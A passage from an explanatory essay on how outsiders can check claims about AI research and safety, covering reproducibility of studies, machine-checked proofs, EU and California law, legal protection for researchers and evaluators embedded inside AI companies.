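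The team at least partly reproduced 86% of the studies that had released both code and data, which must be six of seven, but only 33% of those that had released data alone, or five of 15. Whether the code was tidy or well explained did not seem to matter much.

If the eight abandoned studies count as failures, outsiders confirmed only 11 of 30. The sample is small, and highly cited papers do not represent the whole field. A failed attempt also does not prove that a result is wrong, because the second team may have made a mistake or lacked a detail that the first team forgot to mention. Still, the study is a reason not to treat academic work as the reliable standard for judging companies.

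Gundersen and colleagues chose the papers, ran the experiments and published the failures without needing any company's approval. Studies of closed models are normally in the same position as those eight abandoned studies.

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics offers the clearest contrast. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code.

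Such code is written in a language like Lean, in which every step of a proof has to follow from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. A small program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. A human still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one the paper describes. Apart from that, a reader can check the proof without having access to the model, trusting OpenAI or understanding how the proof works. Merton's universalism applies almost perfectly, since the program accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it.

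Papers without such code still depend on human readers. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. This is also how organized skepticism should work, because the arguments were public and anyone could look for the mistake.

The proofs establish much less about the model than about the theorems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A computer can confirm that a theorem is true, but it can't confirm how many attempts failed, how much the answer cost or whether a person helped. To check those claims, outsiders would have to use the model themselves.

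Nearly all safety claims are of this second type, because they are about the model. "This system will not help anyone build a weapon" cannot be stated precisely in mathematics, because people can phrase a request in endless ways and disagree about what counts as "help." Even if a narrower claim could be stated exactly, nobody knows how to prove it for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and outsiders could not check such a proof without the parameters. Examiners therefore have to rely on tests, and the quality of their conclusions depends on how much access they have.

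### Guaranteed access

A law could give examiners access that a company cannot refuse, and the European Union's AI Act comes closest to doing this. It allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and to demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

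This provision removes the need for an invitation only for the Commission and the experts it chooses. The Commission may use the power to check whether a company is obeying the law or to investigate a serious risk. The provision gives no rights to a professor who wants to study whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier.

The EU's accompanying code of practice goes further by committing signatories to outside evaluation of the most serious risks, with some exceptions, and to giving suitable researchers free access to models after release. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

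California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and describe how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may bring out some of the evidence that companies would not show outside evaluators.

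### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who test a released model without permission may break its terms of service. Trying to make a model misbehave can look like misuse, and a company can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor," in which companies would promise not to punish good-faith research, and hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

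US law gives outside researchers only partial protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime statute, but research on bias or manipulation may not count as security research, and the policy does not stop a company from suing. In October 2024, the US copyright authorities refused to exempt AI researchers from a ban on bypassing technical protections. They reasoned that the researchers' main difficulty was the companies' control over their own platforms. If so, a company can stop a study without legal action by closing the researcher's account.

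Signatories of the EU's code promise not to take legal or technical action against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as protecting users' data. The Transparency Index gives developers a point for disclosing their policy on legal action against good-faith researchers, although disclosing a policy is easier than adopting one that protects researchers.

Legal protection is cheap and would help many more people than appointing a few official examiners would. It would let academics publish awkward results about products already on sale, but it would not give them access to unreleased models or to records of how people use a model.

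### Evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their firms. The companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments.

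Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions. Someone without a product to sell could then judge whether the danger was real, which is one of the hardest questions about withheld research.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations set out what such evaluators would need in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The most important conditions are:

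- Evaluators have the final say over what they write, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
- They have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.
- They may publish, subject only to a temporary removal of sensitive details.
- They have protection from lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

METR's summer investigation of OpenAI would not have met several of these conditions, because OpenAI set the dates, controlled the data and could remove any non-public information without a time limit. Many of the signatories work for evaluators that would gain money and influence from the plan. But the conditions would restrict evaluators as well as companies, and several are ordinary requirements for financial auditors.

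The forum also wants evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 of its own staff to use Claude. Accenture may do excellent work, but it would have a lot to lose from a dispute with Anthropic.

Companies have legitimate worries about giving outsiders access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with an employee's access to several companies would be a much more attractive target, so evaluators will need security as good as the companies' own.

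Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute in public. This is close to what Merton meant by organized skepticism, and it would make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by giving vague assurances. Evaluators would also need the right to add their own questions, or a company could avoid an awkward subject by making no claim about it. Apollo warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

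These checks still depend on the companies' agreement. The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 had "independence by permission," and evaluators inside an AI company will have the same until a law gives them a right to be there. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would require outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Under such a law, METR could write a harsh report without worrying that the next company would refuse it access.
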